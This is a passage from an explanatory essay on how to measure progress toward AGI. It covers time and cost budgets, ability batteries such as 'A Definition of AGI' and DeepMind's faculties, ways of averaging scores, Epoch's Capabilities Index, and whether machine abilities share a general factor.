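In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (who helped write "A Definition of AGI") and Hiscott (2025) add that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at some tasks involving images, sound or using a computer. It also sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks. They expected ordinary engineering to fix such delays, because the speed and cost of reaching a given level of performance had improved dramatically every year. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the speed of current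 systems.

The penalty for unnecessary reasoning makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a system manages its time. Long reasoning helps models with many hard problems, but a model that spends two minutes deciding whether 5.11 is larger than 5.9 has reasoned for much longer than the problem requires. A model that answered easy questions immediately and reasoned for longer about hard ones would do well on both speed tests and power tests.

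The pass mark is harder to defend as a requirement for general intelligence. If half of well-educated adults beat the average on each part, and the ten parts were unrelated, only about one in 1,000 of them would pass all ten. The parts are related, so more would pass, but still no more than half. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person and not just anyone with a college degree. A brilliant mathematician with slow reactions would lose marks on speed, but few people would say they lacked general intelligence.

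### Hardware, copies and money

A machine's response time depends on its whole setup, including its hardware. On hardware 60 times as fast, system B would answer one item a second and beat A by 60 to 40 in a minute instead of losing by 40 to 1, even though its methods and answers would be the same.

The owner could also get that result without faster hardware. Sixty copies of B, each working on a different item, would finish the test in a minute. They would use the same amount of computing as one copy running for an hour, and would cost the same if the owner rents computers by the minute.

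Parallel copies save much less time when each step depends on the one before. Sixty copies can't make a chain of 1,000 dependent calculations 60 times as fast, because each copy would need a result that another had not yet produced. The copies can still raise accuracy by trying different solutions at the same time, if the system can recognise the best one and submit it. A report that gives only the time per task doesn't show this use of computing power.

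ARC-AGI-3's action counts, AI GameStore's paused games and METR's time horizons all leave out how long the model takes. That is reasonable for measuring what a system can do, but it would be misleading in a test of driving, where traffic keeps moving while the system decides. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so a correct decision to brake that takes that long may come too late to prevent a crash.

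### Accuracy at several budgets

Examiners could report accuracy at several fixed budgets of time and money instead of a single time. Suppose system A costs 0.1 cents per item and system B costs 10 cents. The table shows how many of the 60 items each would get right. In the last column, the owner may run up to six copies of B.

| Budget | System A | System B, one copy | System B, up to six copies |
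|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes and $1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 minutes and $6 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 hours and $1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 hours and $6 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With $1 to spend, B gets only ten items right even in two hours, because the money runs out. With $6, one copy needs an hour to finish, but six copies need only ten minutes. Neither the time limit nor the price alone would predict all four results. A reaches its limit early and gains nothing from a larger budget.

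A report like this should state the hardware, the number of copies or attempts, whether the cost includes failed runs, and whether the measured time includes waiting for other software, such as a search engine. Without these details, another laboratory might test the same model and get a very different time.

A test's time limits should depend on the claim being tested. For a task with a natural deadline, such as braking or taking part in a conversation, speed is part of doing it well, and the deadline should set the time limit. For proving a theorem or designing a drug, a correct answer after a week may be far more valuable than a wrong one after a second. If somebody claims that a system matches people across all cognitive tasks, examiners need to include both kinds of task, and the system has to meet the human standard on each.

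Human scores should be reported with the time allowed too. If people have ten minutes for a problem and a machine has a day, the comparison shows only what the machine can do with 144 times as long. Ideally, the same people would attempt each task under several time limits, but they can't attempt a puzzle afresh once they have solved it. Examiners could instead randomly assign people to different limits, such as one minute, ten minutes and two hours. They could then compare people and machines at each limit and see which gained more from extra time.

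## Can one score combine many abilities?

One number can summarise many abilities, but it depends heavily on how the examiner combines them. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for a tenth scores 90% by the ordinary average and zero by the geometric mean. Two research groups have proposed broad sets of tests that draw on human psychology. One gave GPT-5 a total of 57% in 2025, while the other prefers to report a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a total. A third approach combines results from existing benchmarks statistically, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't show that any model is general.

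### From one task to a battery

Psychologists usually judge a person's intelligence with a battery, a set of varied tests whose results they can report separately or together. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, compared this approach with single tests, such as making coffee, on twelve criteria from Legg and Hutter. McPherson objects that success at one task can't show whether a system adapts to unforeseen environments. A single test also gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't distinguish between two systems that both fail or show that one of them is improving.

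McPherson concluded that batteries were better on every criterion, which is too generous. The two examples were ARC-AGI-1 and a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and each covers only a small part of what people can do. A battery is better evidence of generality than a single task only if its tests are varied.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The set of tests in "A Definition of AGI" is much broader. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the marks, and defined AGI as a total of 100%.

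| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
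| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Neither model scored any points for storing new memories. To test this, an examiner might introduce a system to somebody and ask for that person's name the next day, or ask it to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

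Each ability is divided into narrower ones that are scored separately. Planning, the one closest to look-ahead, is worth only 1% of the total. The sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available direct flights and a meeting with a friend. GPT-5 already has that 1%, so a system that could plan a thousand steps further ahead would not score any higher for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The researchers expect the definition to outlast ordinary benchmarks because graders can replace a test that has become too easy. But two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

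Models from 2026 appear to have no official totals. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still took its machine scores from their table. The 57% figure is for a model released in August 2025.

A current model's total score would depend partly on how the grader treated its notes. If the model wrote down the grocery list and read it back the next day, its answer would be right, but the grader might doubt that it had remembered anything. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of similar workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", such as loading a huge amount of text into working memory because the system can't store what it learns, or searching the web because it can't reliably recall what it knows. They argue that relying on working memory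 this way is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

### Regrouping the abilities

The theory does not settle how many abilities to count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also worked on "A Definition of AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues leave out three abilities on the list, smell, touch and movement, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of a robot's sensors or motors. They also combine McGrew's three kinds of speed into one and divide his single ability for long-term storage and retrieval into two.

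Such choices can change a system's total score even when its abilities stay the same. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, and all nine abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%. If storage and retrieval stayed separate but general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one, it would score 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth.

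### DeepMind's ten faculties

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers took a first step toward a broad assessment by proposing levels of AGI. The levels grade a system's breadth separately from its performance, which is measured in percentiles of human performance. But grading breadth requires a list of what a general system must be able to do.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, supply such a list. It starts with eight faculties that they consider the building blocks of human thought:

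- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two more abilities, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Unlike the ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI", this list includes metacognition as a separate ability but not mathematics.

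Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system in three stages. First, examiners give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and include some that isolate a single faculty. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.

Second, they give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. This standard is more explicit than Hendrycks and colleagues' "a well-educated adult".

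Third, they calculate the share of the people that the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 80% of them at reasoning and 30% at learning, the profile shows both numbers. An average of 55% would hide the system's difficulty with learning.

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total or name a score at which a system becomes AGI. They suggest that a system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some ordinary tasks, while one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

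So far, this is a plan for a test, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems. They report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects performance on real tasks.

One proposal is to test a system together with its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and the parts may be hard to separate. People would get the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but can change what the test measures. If everybody can search the web, a history quiz measures skill at searching rather than memory.

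### When strengths can't make up for weaknesses

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets a strength make up for a weakness. The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both in one family,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the weakest score. The table applies these rules to three imaginary systems and to GPT-5's latest published profile.

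| Rule | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | Nine at 100%, one at 10% | All ten at 60% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 91% | 60% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 79% | 60% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 60% | 0% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 10% | 60% | 0% |

The second system scores higher than the third on the geometric mean but lower on the harmonic mean. The choice of mean can also make the same improvement look trivial or dramatic. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a 30% score in memory storage. Compared with GPT-5's latest profile, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from zero to 54%.

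Fourati favours stricter rules because abilities depend on one another, and a system's weakest part may limit the whole system. But the strictest rules give almost every uneven system a score near zero, which hides real progress. Fourati therefore averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, which would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number and reported a mean of 16%. Using a millionth of full marks reproduces that result, while using 1% would have given about 39%. The ability scores come from an earlier version of "A Definition of AGI" that gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. AI GameStore's geometric mean has a similar weakness because it depends on counting every result below 1 as 1.

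Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% in different versions, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 later scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that score alone doesn't show that its memory and hearing were near the human level.

Strict rules also give absurd results for some people. A blind person might earn nothing for visual processing, and the geometric mean would then give that person a general intelligence score of zero. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Examiners could exempt the senses, but they would then be relying on their own judgment, rather than the formula, to decide which abilities are essential.

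Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores because a total is convenient, but warn that the total could be misleading. A system could score 90% with no memory storage and still be severely limited by "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the profile of separate scores with the total. Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall average, but they do describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties, and a system with even one weak faculty would not meet that description.

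A verbal definition of AGI can also contain a rule for combining abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Because the definition requires "most" tasks rather than "all", a system could pass despite one serious weakness.

By that definition, Mollick considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From one prompt, it worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with coloured lights and wrote six games for it, although he knew of no public instructions for doing this. He still found that AI falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one experienced user's impression, with no human comparison group, but it suggests that uneven ability remained a problem in late 2026.

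### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many existing benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability", rather than starting from a list of human abilities. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, if an old model and a newer one were both tested on benchmark A, and the newer one and a current model were both tested on benchmark B, the newer model's results link the other two.

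For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that converts a value on the index into an expected score. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's value on the index, d is the value at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. If d is 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 170 about 98%. A steeper curve means that the benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly saturated over a smaller range of the index.

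The latest frontier value appears to be 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. A slightly older table from Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 162.5, with an uncertainty range of 159.3 to 165.8. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, a difference well within the uncertainty.

The rise from 162.5 to 174 took about five months, while the earlier trend was about 14 points a year. But these two scores may not be on exactly the same scale, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. GPT-4, for example, has a score of 126 in Epoch AI's table and 122 on Globaia's chart.

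The index is a good way to track overall progress after individual benchmarks saturate. It can't establish generality, because it reflects only the abilities its benchmarks measure. Two models with the same score may also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in Earthborne Rangers, even though frontier models had set a series of records on the index that year.

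### Do machine abilities rise and fall together?

A single scale works best when systems that do well on one test also do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people and proposed that a general factor, g, explained it. One weighted total typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people in their test results.

Language models show the pattern even more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On eight benchmarks with enough data, every pair of scores was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.82. A single weighted total of the scores accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

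These correlations are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Krakauer points out that early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, so scores from models of different years will correlate even if the abilities tested have little else in common. Scores may also rise together because models learn from overlapping collections of text and companies deliberately improve them on well-known benchmarks.

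The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, one weighted total accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that, with reasoning models, skill at long searches has begun to separate from breadth of knowledge. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

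Scores on two abilities can be perfectly correlated across models even if no model has balanced abilities. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 90% in mathematics and 4%, 6% and 9% in memory. The correlation is perfect, but every model scores ten times higher in mathematics than in memory. If all three scored zero for memory, their memory scores would not vary, so a statistical analysis of the variation between models would not reveal the weakness.

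*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that a common factor describes an association between scores, not a mechanism inside the systems. Anyone who wants to use it to predict performance on new kinds of task has to test those predictions on such tasks.

### Strange intelligence and the human yardstick

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that all intelligent beings fit on one scale. They describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, which becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman skill with errors few people would make, because these systems have a very different structure and history from people.

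They argue that any single score for such a system would be arbitrary, because an examiner would have to divide all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. If one reasonable method gives a system a score of 3.56, another will give it a very different score. GPT-5's totals, which range from 47% to 61%, are a small example.

They also object to making people the standard, because a list of human abilities favors what our species happens to do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence, although they can't spell, and people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of π in their heads.

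A strange mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by an optical illusion does not prove that a person lacks it. A high IQ score also does not prove that a machine has broad abilities, because correlations found in people may not hold for machines.

Defenders of a human yardstick can reply that the usual definition of AGI explicitly refers to people. A machine that could navigate by electric fields but could not learn a new job might be highly intelligent in another sense, but it would not match people on most or all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues call people the only existing example of general intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute. Burnell and colleagues say more cautiously that their list is a practical starting point and that machines will probably develop abilities it doesn't cover.

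The reply is convincing about whose abilities to use, and it also partly solves the problem of weights. A system that matched people on every listed ability would match them under any weights. Weights matter when a system is ahead on some abilities and behind on others, as GPT-5 was. A profile is then more informative than a total, because readers can see which weaknesses matter for their purpose.

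According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it is an open question whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine, and decades of testing people cannot answer it. When a person repeats a list of 20 digits, the examiner learns something about memory, because the person can no longer see or hear the digits. A language model may still have the digits in its input, so a correct answer may show only that it can copy them.
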